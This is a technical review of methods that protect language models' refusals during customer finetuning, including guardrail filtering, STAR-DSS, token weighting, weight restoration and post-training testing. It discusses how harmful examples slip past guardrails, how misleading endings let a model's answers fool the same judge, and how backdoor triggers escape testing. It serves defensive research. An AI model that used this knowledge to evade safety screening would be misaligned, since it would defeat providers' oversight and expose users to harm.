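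Granite Guardian-3.1-2B's average score stayed near 0 throughout the responses in PureBad and near 1 throughout the responses in GSM8K, a set of math problems. In a single response that shifted between safe and harmful text, Llama Guard-3-8B's score rose over the safe passages and dropped sharply at the harmful one.

This protects against mixed text because each passage's score depends only on the words up to that point. If the guardrail gives the 40 harmful words a low score when they appear, nothing later in the conversation can raise it. Later text can, however, change a verdict on the whole conversation.

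The paper interprets the score as an estimate of how likely the response is to continue safely. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers didn't sample continuations to see how often they were safe. It's also a little odd that the score recovers after a harmful passage. The harmful words are still in the text, so a guardrail that scored all of it should keep the score low. The recovery is useful here, since it lets the model learn from the harmless text that follows. But it suggests that the guardrail gives a lot of weight to the most recent words, which may be why it makes mistakes on mixed text.

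Scores for partial text can also change abruptly. *Safety Reconstructed* scored increasingly long portions of prompts from XSTest, a safety benchmark, and found sudden jumps in several guardrails' scores. If the score for a harmful response drops a few words late, the model learns the opening at nearly full strength, and training on the opening causes much of the damage to a model's refusals. However, those tests used prompts. A guardrail scoring a response already has the request, so it may recognise "First, you need to" as the start of a harmful answer.

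### The weighted loss

The training method, STAR-DSS (DSS stands for dynamic safety shaping), divides each response into chunks of about five words. Let V be the guardrail's score at the end of a chunk. The loss for each token in the chunk is

V · CE + (1 − V) · λ · KL

CE is the cross-entropy loss on that token, which is the ordinary finetuning loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's and is zero when the two agree. The constant λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and the researchers used 0.5.

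For a chunk with V = 0.9, the loss is 0.9·CE + 0.05·KL, which is close to ordinary training. For a chunk with V = 0.1, the loss is 0.1·CE + 0.45·KL, so the KL penalty has 4.5 times the weight of CE. If CE is 2 and KL is 1, the first chunk's loss is 1.85, of which 1.8 comes from CE. The second chunk's loss is 0.65, of which 0.45 comes from the KL penalty.

A simplified case shows what this does to the model. Suppose the first token of a reply can only be "First", which begins a harmful answer, or "I", which begins a refusal. The original model gives "First" a probability q of 0.1%, and the training example contains "First". At the start of training, KL is zero and has no effect, so V alone sets the strength of the push: about 0.9 for the first chunk and 0.1 for the second. As the probability p of "First" rises, the penalty pushes back. The two forces balance when

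p · [log(p/(1−p)) − log(q/(1−q))] = V / ((1−V)·λ)

p settles above 99.99% when V = 0.9 and at about 5% when V = 0.1. The penalty stops the rise, which the smaller weight on the ordinary loss would only slow. The guardrail scored the lock conversation at 0.69. If its first chunk got the same score, p would settle at about 61%, whereas filtering with a threshold of 0.5 would let p rise towards 100%.

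The calculation also shows that the method barely helps when the guardrail gives a harmful passage a score of 0.99, because the model then learns the passage almost exactly as it would in ordinary training. This probably applies to many misses, since guardrails give most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, as an earlier section explained.

STAR-DSS may still limit the damage from these misses through the harmful examples that the guardrail catches. Filtering deletes those examples, but STAR-DSS keeps them and penalizes the model for departing from the original model, which usually refuses such requests. If 82 of the lock firm's 100 harmful conversations get low scores, training on those 82 reinforces the original refusals while training on the other 18 weakens them. Refusals on different subjects begin with similar words, so the reinforcement probably helps on the missed subjects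 too. This effect would be weaker if the guardrail missed nearly every harmful example in the file.

### Results compared with filtering

The researchers compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using Granite Guardian-3.1-2B for both. They tested two kinds of upload, one entirely harmful and one mostly mathematics, each with and without trusted safe examples that the provider adds to the training data. The table gives safety scores on HEx-PHI and then AdvBench. The original model scored 75.45 and 90.19.

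| Upload | Safe examples added | Filtering | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad only | No | 56.36 / 79.23 | 72.12 / 89.42 |
| PureBad only | Yes | 91.52 / 99.23 | 93.03 / 99.62 |
| GSM8K with 5% PureBad | No | 41.82 / 55.19 | 85.45 / 95.00 |
| GSM8K and PureBad, 9 to 1 | Yes | 83.33 / 94.23 | 86.06 / 97.50 |

STAR-DSS did better in every row, but its advantage was much smaller when the provider added safe examples. The largest gain was on the file with 5% harmful examples, which is the most realistic upload for an honest customer. With that file, STAR-DSS reached 36.39% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 34.65% after filtering, so the penalty didn't stop the model from learning the task.

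The paper reports that STAR-DSS beats filtering by 20.41% on PureBad, which is the average of relative improvements of 28% on HEx-PHI and 13% on AdvBench. In percentage points, the improvements are 15.8 and 10.2.

Two larger models also stayed safe after training on PureBad with STAR-DSS. Llama-2-7B-Chat kept its original AdvBench score of 99.81, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 73.65 to 86.15. The rise is hard to explain, because the penalty only pulls a model towards its original behaviour. The method also worked on harmful examples from BeaverTails. After training on them, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 95.96 on AdvBench, compared with 5.0 after ordinary finetuning.

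In a further test, the method kept the AdvBench score above 98 as the harmful share of the data rose from 0% to 80%, but the score fell to 89.42 at 100%. The scores at 80% are identical to those for PureBad with safe examples added, so the rest of each file apparently consisted of safe examples. The drop at 100% may therefore be due to the lack of safe examples.

### How much does the fine-grained scoring add?

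Unlike filtering, STAR-DSS scores each part of a response separately, and it penalises changes in the model's behaviour on harmful text instead of deleting the text. On PureBad, the scores are near 0 throughout, so scoring the parts separately should make little difference for most examples. Much of the gain there probably comes from the penalty.

One could test this by giving each response a single score and using it to weight the whole response in the same loss. The closest test in the paper compares chunk sizes, but the largest chunk is only 15 words. The researchers ran this comparison on the deliberately mixed text, where separate scores should matter most.

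| Words per chunk | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.92 | 73.64 |
| 5 | 82.88 | 70.60 |
| 10 | 84.23 | 68.48 |
| 15 | 81.54 | 65.15 |

Smaller chunks generally gave safer models, although 10-word chunks did slightly better than 5-word chunks on AdvBench. Shrinking the chunks from 15 words to 1 made 28 more answers safe on each benchmark, out of 330 on HEx-PHI and 520 on AdvBench, which is a modest gain for several times as much scoring. Even with 15-word chunks, the model was far safer than the one trained on filtered data, which scored 14.81 on AdvBench.

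The researchers also varied λ on the file with 5% harmful examples. AdvBench scores were between 94 and 95 for λ from 0.25 to 1, and fell to 82.12 at λ = 2. They chose 0.5 because it did best, and the main results table reports the file's score at that setting. Choosing λ on the test benchmarks makes the result look slightly too good, but scores differ little near the best value.

### Does a weaker guardrail make the model less safe?

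*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* compares drops in AdvBench score to show that STAR-DSS tolerates guardrail errors. Filtering loses 22.88 points "under higher FN rates", while STAR-DSS loses only 3.84. The table gives the scores after training on PureBad with each guardrail.

| Guardrail | Misses on PureBad | Filtering, AdvBench | STAR-DSS, AdvBench | STAR-DSS, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
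| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 79.23 | 89.42 | 72.12 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | – | 85.58 | 72.12 |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | – | 87.88 | 69.09 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 56.35 | 90.19 | 75.45 |

The two drops come from different comparisons. The 22.88-point drop is the difference between filtering with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B and filtering with Llama Guard-3-8B, whose miss rate is six times as high. The 3.84-point drop matches the difference between the two Granite Guardian models, which both miss 3%. With STAR-DSS, switching from Granite Guardian-3.1-2B to Llama Guard-3-8B raises the score by 0.77 points, from 89.42 to 90.19.

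The corrected comparison is more favourable to the method than the published one, but it contradicts the paper's statement that safety under STAR-DSS correlates with the guardrail's false-negative rate. Among these four guardrails, the one with the most misses produced the safest model on both benchmarks. The differences are a few points, each from a single reported score, so they don't show that misses help. They suggest that, on a file full of harmful examples, a miss rate of up to 18% has little effect on safety.

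The model trained with Llama Guard-3-8B also has the same two safety scores as the original model, to two decimal places. This could be a coincidence, since a HEx-PHI score is only the share of 330 answers that were safe. It could also be a copying error, though not of the whole row, because the model's accuracy on two knowledge tests differs slightly from the original's. The conclusion would be much the same without this result. The best remaining evidence would be Llama Guard-3-1B, which missed 15% and whose model scored 1.5 points lower on AdvBench than the one trained with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B.

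### What the theorem proves

The paper also gives a theorem that limits how harmful a model can become under STAR-DSS:

Harm(finetuned) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2ε) + δ

Harm is the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a random prompt. The divergence ε is the average KL between the finetuned and original models over whole responses. The last term, δ, is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate, the highest probability that it scores any given harmful chunk as safe. The paper takes this to mean that a better guardrail gives a safer finetuned model.

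The inequality is true, but the last term does no work. The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions. For any prompt, it limits the difference between the two models' chances of a harmful response to √(KL/2). Averaging over prompts gives the paper's Lemma 4:

Harm(finetuned) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2ε)

This is already the theorem without δ, and it holds for any two models, however they were trained. The proof then divides harmful responses into those where the guardrail would flag at least one chunk and those where it would flag none. It uses Lemma 4 for the first group and δ for the second, although Lemma 4 already covers both. Adding δ only loosens the bound, and the theorem would still hold with any other positive number in its place.

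The definition of δ is also a problem, because δ is the worst-case chance of missing a chunk. A guardrail that reads its score directly from the token scores always gives the same text the same score, so its chance of missing a particular chunk is either 0 or 1. If it misses even one chunk, δ is 1 and the theorem's bound on harm exceeds 100%. Granite Guardian's 3% miss rate on PureBad can't be used as δ because it is an average over whole examples. In the proof, δ also applies to responses that the finetuned model writes, whereas false negatives in screening occur in the customer's training data.

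Missed training examples could still enter the theorem through ε, since training on them moves the model away from the original. Lemma 2 tries to limit this movement using the training loss:

ε ≤ (average loss) / (λ · smallest value of 1 − V)

When V is close to 1 in any chunk, the divisor is close to 0 and the limit on ε becomes very large. With λ = 0.5 and one chunk at V = 0.99, ε could be as large as 200 times the loss. The theorem gives an informative bound only when ε is below 0.5, because √(2ε) is otherwise at least 1. Most chunks of ordinary customer data have a V near 1, and so do the missed examples that matter here. The proof of Lemma 2 also has a gap, because it equates divergence measured on the training responses with divergence measured on the model's own responses.

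According to the theorem, a model can't become much more harmful if it stays very close to the original. The theorem doesn't show how misses cause harm, or that STAR-DSS keeps the model close when there are misses. Showing this would require a bound on ε in terms of the number of missed examples and how much weight training gives them. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

### Tests by other groups

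In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared STAR-DSS with their own defence and several others on larger models. They finetuned each model on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K. A classifier judged the models' answers to harmful questions from BeaverTails. The table gives the results in percent, first for ordinary finetuning and then for STAR-DSS.

| Model | Harmful rate | Accuracy on mathematics |
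|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 / 16.8 | 64.7 / 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 / 10.0 | 77.0 / 80.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.3 / 20.0 | 90.7 / 90.8 |

STAR-DSS reduced harm in all three models. For Llama 3 8B, it prevented most of the increase caused by the harmful examples. Ordinary finetuning on mathematics alone gave a harmful rate of 15.1%, the harmful examples added 12.5 points, and STAR-DSS prevented 10.8 of those points. With STAR-DSS, the harmful rate stayed between 16.8% and 18.3% as the harmful share of the file varied from 5% to 20%.

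But the method lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on mathematics by 7.6 points, though it had slightly raised the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model in the original paper. The loss was about as large when the training file contained no harmful examples, so the harmful data can't be the cause. It didn't occur with the other two models, or when Llama 3 8B learned to classify film reviews or news. The method also gave less protection on questions from other sources. On HarmBench, it reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 28.75% to 24.50%.

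Liu and colleagues also tested an older method, which Qi and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper on shallow alignment. It needs no guardrail and penalises change most heavily at the first five tokens of every response. In the original STAR-DSS experiment on PureBad, it scored far lower than STAR-DSS on AdvBench (51.54 against 89.42). In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it gave Llama 3 8B a harmful rate of 17.6%, about the same as STAR-DSS, and an accuracy of 67.6%. The guardrail's scores therefore seem to add much less in some settings than the original paper suggests. Both comparisons warrant caution, because researchers may tune their own methods better than the ones they compare them with.

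STAR-DSS did little to reduce toxic replies in the second test. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 22,000 conversations, 10% of them toxic. The toxic replies agreed with offensive statements, expressed prejudice, or ignored signs that the user was at risk. The researchers then had the model continue 1,000 toxic conversations. A classifier labeled 59.6% of its replies toxic after ordinary finetuning and 54.3% after STAR-DSS, compared with 13.1% after finetuning on clean conversations.

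Cheruvu and colleagues blame the guardrail, a Llama Guard 3 model that was poor at recognising these kinds of toxicity. This is plausible because a reply that agrees with an offensive remark may not break any rule in the guardrail's policy. If the reply scores near 1 throughout, STAR-DSS trains on it almost normally.

However, one STAR-DSS training run also failed to converge, and another converged but produced a model with a perplexity of about 229 on ordinary conversation, compared with 5.83 for ordinary finetuning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Misses can't explain this result, because a guardrail that scored everything as safe would have made STAR-DSS the same as ordinary finetuning. Cheruvu and colleagues suspect a conflict between the weighting and the penalty. The cause could also be their training setup, which used a compressed form of LoRA and different settings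 from the original paper. Results from a model this damaged provide little evidence of how well the method works when training succeeds, but they show that a provider can't assume the published settings will work on its own system.

Neither group repeated the original experiment on PureBad, so its central result, that a guardrail with an 18% miss rate did as well as one with 3%, still comes from one paper.

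### Token weights without a guardrail

Two methods from 2026 also treat parts of a response differently but get their signal from language models instead of a guardrail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, train two reference models, one on harmful examples and one on good examples of the customer's kind of task. Each token in the customer's data gets the score

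log P(token | harmful model) − log P(token | task model)

TOSS scores each token by comparing the probabilities that a harmful model and a task model give it. The score is the natural log of the harmful model's probability divided by the task model's. If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the task model gives it 0.01, the score is about 3.9. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, it is about −0.7. TOSS removes the 10% of tokens with the highest scores from the loss and trains normally on the rest.

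Li and colleagues used 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each finetuned model's answers with those of a model trained on all of them. For Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o preferred TOSS's answers 88% of the time on HEx-PHI and 68% of the time on ordinary tasks. For SEAL, a method that drops whole examples, the figures were 69% and 57%. These are preferences between two answers, so they don't show how often either model gave a harmful one.

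A more direct test averaged TOSS's token scores over each example and dropped the highest-scoring examples whole. This worked substantially worse than removing individual tokens, which supports the idea that harmless and harmful material often occur in the same example. But the comparison may have been unfair. About 20% of the examples were harmful, so if this version dropped only 10% of all examples, at least half of the harmful ones stayed in the data. Removing 10% of the tokens could reach the worst parts of many more examples. Ignoring the first five tokens of every response also improved safety, but it made the model worse at its task.

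In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare an aligned model with a copy whose alignment they deliberately broke. Their method, DR-SFT, weights each training token by roughly 2r/(1+r), capped at 1, where r is the aligned model's probability for the token divided by the broken model's. A token gets full weight if both models assign it the same probability, and a weight of 0.2 if the broken model assigns it nine times the aligned model's probability.

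The table gives the harmful rate after ordinary finetuning, followed by the rate after DR-SFT. The harmful data was PureBad, either alone or within examples that also contained harmless task material.

| Model | PureBad alone | Mixed with mathematics | Mixed with dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.8 / 2.1 | 42.2 / 1.3 | 77.2 / 48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.1 / 1.8 | 81.2 / 33.3 | 83.3 / 40.9 |
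| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5 / 3.9 | 91.5 / 42.0 | 90.0 / 75.4 |

DR-SFT nearly eliminated the damage from separate harmful examples, but with mixed examples the harmful rate was still at least 33% in five of the six cases. The amount of training differed between columns, but that seems unlikely to explain such large gaps. Mixed examples did damage even when they made up only 1% of the mathematics data, where Qwen's harmful rate was 31.8% after ordinary finetuning and 16.3% after DR-SFT. An and colleagues didn't test STAR-DSS on this data, so it is unclear whether using a guardrail's scores would have worked better.

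Replacing the guardrail doesn't eliminate misses. The broken model must learn to recognise harmful text from 2,500 unsafe examples. When that number was cut to 250, Llama 2 7B's harmful rate after DR-SFT on BeaverTails rose from 14.3% to 19.8%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also fail on kinds of harm those examples don't cover, much as a guardrail can miss a harm outside its taxonomy.

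## What else can limit the damage after a miss?

A provider can't remove the harmful examples its guardrail missed, because it doesn't know which ones they are. But it can add refusals to the data, reduce the influence of harmful examples during training, restore some of the original weights afterwards, or test the finished model before release. Adding refusals is the simplest method and did well in the few direct tests. Restoring weights has the broadest evidence, from 125 finetuned models. But each method relies on its own sample of harmful prompts or answers, and may fail on kinds of harm that the sample leaves out. The experiments used models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

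### Adding refusals to the data

The provider can mix trusted examples, in which harmful requests get safe responses, into each customer's file. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with PureBad, with and without Granite Guardian as a filter. The original model's safety scores were 75.45 on HEx-PHI and 90.19 on AdvBench.

| Training data | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
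|---|---|---|
| PureBad | 4.85 | 3.27 |
| PureBad and safe examples | 46.36 | 68.65 |
| Filtered PureBad | 56.36 | 79.23 |
| Filtered PureBad and safe examples | 91.52 | 99.23 |

On AdvBench's 520 prompts, the model trained on filtered data alone gave about 108 unsafe answers. Adding the safe examples cut this to 4, fewer than the original model's 51.

A simple calculation shows why the two measures work well together. Suppose the model treats all harmful requests alike and begins a refusal with probability p. If training includes k leaked examples and s refusals, the loss on the first token is

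−s · log(p) − k · log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = s/(s + k). With 18 leaked examples and 100 refusals, p is 85%, and with 3 leaked examples it is 97%. Filtering lowers k, and mixing raises s. A model that always picks the most likely token would refuse whenever p is above one half, so its safety score can be much higher than p. Training also starts from a model that already refuses and usually stops before reaching this minimum.

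If the calculation is roughly right, the number of refusals needed should grow with the number of leaks. A customer with 100,000 conversations and 180 leaks would need about 1,000 refusals for the same protection the lock firm gets from 100.

Refusals in the finetuning data can help a lot even without a filter. A model finetuned on nine parts mathematics, one part PureBad and one part safe examples scored 89.50 on AdvBench, almost the same as before finetuning. Filtering the customer's part of that data raised the score to 94.23. Accuracy on mathematics was about 35% in both cases.

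The provider doesn't need to know which examples leaked, but it helps if the refusals cover similar subjects. Yang and colleagues added as many refusals as harmful pairs to CHEAT, a task of detecting AI-polished abstracts. When the refusals came from the same source as the harmful pairs, the average harmful rate across five models fell from 56.2% to 7.3%. When they came from a different source, it fell from 44.8% to 13.4%, and Mistral's rate fell only from 57.3% to 35.6%. The second test was easier in one respect, since it seems to have used 500 harmful pairs rather than 1,500. Adding refusals didn't reduce average accuracy on the task in either test.

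The main objection to using safe examples is that the model may start refusing harmless requests. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* lists this among the reasons a provider might not use them, along with cost and the difficulty of tuning. Accuracy barely changed in the paper's tests, but these consist of knowledge questions that a model has little reason to refuse. A safety score well above the original model's could mean better judgement or just more refusals. Testing the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, would help to tell which.

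### Why selecting data isn't enough

SEAL also starts from a trusted safe set, but it uses the set to train a selector that ranks the customer's examples. It then finetunes on the top 80% of those examples, without adding the safe ones. On PureBad, SEAL scored 8.27 on AdvBench, compared with 68.65 for adding safe examples to the unfiltered file.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* attributes the low score to the lack of safe examples, which leaves nothing in training to counteract the harmful ones that get through. The fixed quota also lowers the score. Every example in PureBad is harmful, so keeping 80% of the file has the same effect as using a guardrail with an 80% false-negative rate, however good the ranking is.

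Only about a tenth of the customer's data in the mostly mathematical file was harmful, so SEAL's quota of dropping a fifth could have removed all of it. SEAL still scored only 15.77, which suggests that its selector kept many of the harmful examples. Adding safe examples to the same data, with no selection, gave 89.50. A provider with a trusted safe set therefore seems to gain far more from training on it than from using it only to rank other data.

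### Reducing the pull of harmful examples

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) changes both the original safety training and the later finetuning so that the model learns little from harmful examples.

During alignment, they train the model on refusals as usual and add a penalty for what they call sharpness. Let L be the model's loss on a set of harmful answers. Sharpness is the most that L could fall if the weights moved a small fixed distance:

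sharpness = L(current weights) − lowest L within that distance

An aligned model has a high L because it gives harmful answers a low probability. If L is 5.0 and a small step could bring it down to 4.2, the sharpness is 0.8. Reducing the sharpness to 0.1 makes the loss nearly flat around the model, so harmful examples produce small gradients and change the weights only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the lowest nearby loss with a single step of training on harmful answers. They strengthen the penalty only when ordinary alignment isn't reducing the sharpness fast enough.

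During alignment, the software also calculates how one step of harmful training would change the model's weights, then trains the model to still refuse harmful requests after such a step.

During finetuning, the method compares two probabilities for each customer example: that of the customer's response and that of a standard refusal to the same prompt. It turns their ratio into a score r, and the scores determine how much each example counts within its batch:

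r = log(P(response) / P(refusal))

weight of example i = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ exp(r_j / τ)

The constant τ controls how much the weights differ. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch contains two harmless conversations, which score 2 and 1, and the lock conversation, which scores −2. The harmless ones get weights of 72% and 27%, and the lock conversation gets about 1%, instead of the third it would get in ordinary training.

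The weighting depends on what the model would refuse, so it can suppress a harmful example that a guardrail labelled safe. It fails on examples that the model would readily answer, but those probably do less damage. A greater danger is that the model gradually learns to comply, which raises the weights of the remaining harmful examples. The rehearsal is meant to prevent this.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after finetuning on files in which 20% of the examples were harmful. Each cell gives the harmful rate, then the score on the customer's task, both in percent. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on trusted safe examples, and it limits how far the weights can move. Booster uses a penalty like Antibody's during alignment, but at a constant strength.

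| Task | Ordinary finetuning | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 36.3 / 92.7 | 22.9 / 92.5 | 14.3 / 92.6 | 1.5 / 93.6 |
| News topics | 34.6 / 85.4 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 1.2 / 87.3 |
| Mathematics | 23.9 / 10.9 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 |
| General instructions | 39.5 / 61.4 | 11.4 / 57.6 | 36.9 / 65.2 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

Antibody nearly eliminated the damage on three tasks, but its harmful rate on general instructions was still 24.2%, about twice Lisa's. That experiment used 100 passes over the data instead of 20 and only one training run, so the higher rate could be due to the longer training, the more varied task or, in part, chance.

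All three parts of the method contributed on the mathematics task. The sharpness penalty alone lowered the harmful rate from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weighting brought it to 4.4%, and adding the rehearsal brought it to 1.2%. With only 5% harmful data, which is closer to what a filter might leave, the full method gave a rate of 1.1%, almost the same as its 1.0% on clean data. Ordinary finetuning gave 10.7% with 5% harmful data and 2.1% on clean data.

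These results may overstate the protection against unfamiliar harms, because the harmful examples used in alignment, the ones in the customer's file and the test questions all come from BeaverTails, although the alignment and customer examples don't overlap. The weights in each batch add up to 1, so a batch of only harmful examples still trains the model at full strength. The weighting would therefore do little against a file like PureBad, and the experiments went no higher than 25% harmful data. Each extra token also lowers the probability of a whole response, so unless the software corrects for length, a long harmless answer could get less weight than a short harmful one.

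The main practical objection is that the provider has to redo the safety training. Each alignment step needs about four gradient calculations instead of one, though the provider has to do this training only once per base model. Finetuning then needs an extra calculation for each example to find the probability of a refusal. A company that hosts finetuning for dozens of open models may not want to realign them all.

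### Comparing defences under one protocol

It is hard to tell from separate papers which defence works best. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) counted 24 recent defences and found that researchers had tested over 60% of them on a combination of datasets not used for any other defence. Its benchmark runs different defences on the same tasks with the same shares of harmful data.

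Researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on seven tasks with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data, then measured how often it answered AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase. With ordinary LoRA finetuning, this rate rose from as low as 13% on clean data to over 62% with 30% harmful data. With Lisa, it rose from 17% to 49%. Vaccine, which perturbs the model's internal activations during alignment to make them more robust, was little better than ordinary finetuning, with rates of 41% to 58% at 30% harmful data.

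However, Lisa did worse than the other two on clean data, with rates of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25%. This matters because a file that has been through a guardrail usually contains far less than 5% harmful data. A defence that helps when 30% of the data is harmful may be a poor choice if it makes finetuning on nearly clean data less safe.

Another important limitation of the benchmark is that it doesn't measure accuracy on the customer's own task. It measures only general knowledge and conversation, which hardly changed. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Lisa protected the model well on the mathematics file, but accuracy on mathematics was only 16.68%, less than half of what mixing in safe examples achieved. Results for Vaccine conflict even on general knowledge. It scored about 45% on MMLU in the benchmark but 9.39% after training on PureBad, where ordinary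 finetuning scored 47.18%. Differences in models and settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

A newer comparison, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after testing attacks and defences from before, during and after finetuning. Defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another, and their success depended on both the model and its existing alignment. Some of the attacks tamper with the weights directly, so the finding covers more than leaked examples, but it still gives providers a reason to test a defence on their own models.

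### Restoring some of the original weights

After finetuning, the provider still has the original aligned model. Copying back all its weights would restore the refusals but erase the customer's finetuning. Yang and colleagues look for a small set of weights that strongly affects refusals but has little effect on the customer's task.

A model's "harmful direction" summarises how it internally represents a harmful request. It is the average of the model's activations over 256 harmful prompts, recorded at each prompt's last token in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Finetuning shifts this direction. The cosine similarity between the original and finetuned models' directions, which is 1 if they are identical, had averages ranging from 0.40 to 0.82 across the five models.

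The algorithm then repeats these steps for up to 20 rounds:

1. Calculate how a change in each weight would affect the similarity between the two directions.
2. Find the weights for which moving back towards the original value would increase the similarity.
3. From these, take the 0.2% with the strongest effect and copy in their original values.

For example, suppose finetuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.56. The algorithm considers restoring it only if lowering it would bring the directions closer together.

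An optional rollback protects performance on the customer's task. If performance falls by more than 5% in the first five rounds, the algorithm starts again. In each new round, it undoes the fifth of the restorations that most affect the model's response to harmless prompts from the customer's data.

Across 125 finetuned models, the average harmful rate fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93% in relative terms. For the 25 of these models that Yang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's misses, task performance fell by an average of about 1.5 percentage points. Gemma's harmful rate fell from 46.6% to 2.3% in the model trained on SQL with the misses, and from 39.4% to 6.9% in the model trained on toxicity detection.

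The method also worked on larger and newer models. Finetuning with 1,500 harmful pairs raised Qwen 2.5 32B's harmful rate from 2.4% to between 51% and 55%, and the repair lowered it to between 4% and 5%.

The repair needs harmful prompts, but apparently not a wide variety of them. Cutting the prompts from 14 categories to 2 in most cases changed the harmful rate by less than 2 percentage points. This suggests that the repair can restore refusals on subjects its prompts don't cover, which is useful when nobody knows what the guardrail missed. But it depends on the original model recognising harm, so it can't restore a refusal that the model never gave.

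The results on other test questions were also good, with one clear exception. After training on toxicity detection with 1,500 harmful pairs, the repaired Mistral model still answered 47.3% of HEx-PHI's questions harmfully, compared with 35.5% for the original.

The repaired models may also refuse harmless prompts, because in all five models the average activations for those prompts ended up closer to the original harmful direction than they were before finetuning. The task scores might not reveal these refusals. Yang and colleagues see the shift in activations as a benefit, because some repaired models refuse harmful prompts that the original model answered.

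A hosted service may be unable to use the rollback, because it often has no test of the customer's task. Only 9 of the 125 models triggered it, and for most of those the loss without it was between 3% and 5%. On CHEAT with 1,500 harmful pairs, restoring weights reduced the harmful rate more than adding refusals did (to 3.1% against 7.3%), but it lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points, while adding refusals didn't lower it. The repair also adds time to every job. An optimised version running on one A100 GPU took 10 minutes for a model with 2 billion parameters, 47 minutes for 7 billion and almost four hours for 32 billion.

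### Testing the finished model

Microsoft describes two automatic checks for finetuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. The first is the check of the training file described earlier. The second comes after training, when Microsoft simulates conversations with the finetuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the training run.

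Testing the finetuned model can catch damage that no data filter could find, including when the model stops refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data or on the refuse-then-comply pattern described earlier. Testing can also be easier than filtering, because it only has to detect that the model's behaviour has changed, while a filter has to classify every example correctly.

Large changes are easy to detect. In Yang and colleagues' 25 comparisons, the average harmful rate was 4.7% after training on clean data and 30.8% with the misses, so 100 test questions would produce about 5 harmful answers in the first case and 31 in the second. Detecting a small change takes many more questions, roughly 1,200 to distinguish a harmful rate of 3% from a known rate of 2%. Generating and judging that many answers still takes little computing compared with most training jobs.

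However, the test can miss the same topics as the filter. Both of Microsoft's checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. Burglary isn't on the list, so the lock conversation could pass the first check, and the second might not include any questions about breaking into a flat. If training on the conversation weakened refusals in general, questions about violence could still reveal the problem. If it weakened only refusals about burglary, both checks would miss the problem.

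Overlap of this kind makes two checks look safer than they are. Suppose that 10% of damaging jobs involve a harm that neither check covers. Of the rest, the filter misses 18% and the test misses 20%, independently. The share that gets past both is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.18 × 0.20 = 13%

Overall, the filter misses 26% of damaging jobs and the test misses 28%. The share that gets past both is about twice the 7% that multiplying these rates would give.

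Using the same guardrail to screen the data and judge the answers creates another shared weakness. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* found that a model trained on PureBad with the misleading endings learned to add the same ending to its own harmful answers. The ending that got training examples past the guardrail could then get the model's answers past it in testing. GPT-4o still judged most of that model's answers unsafe, so a judge from a different developer can help. The provider can also test subjects outside the filter's taxonomy. Neither change would reliably expose a backdoor, because the test questions are unlikely to contain its trigger.

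The main drawback of testing is that it finds the problem only after the provider has paid for the training, and it doesn't identify the examples responsible. Microsoft asks the customer to review the data and resubmit it, but the customer may not know what to remove. A provider could instead restore some of the original weights in models that fail and test them again, which would limit the repair work to the jobs that need it. The second test should use different questions from the ones that guided the repair, because otherwise a model that refuses only the earlier questions could pass.
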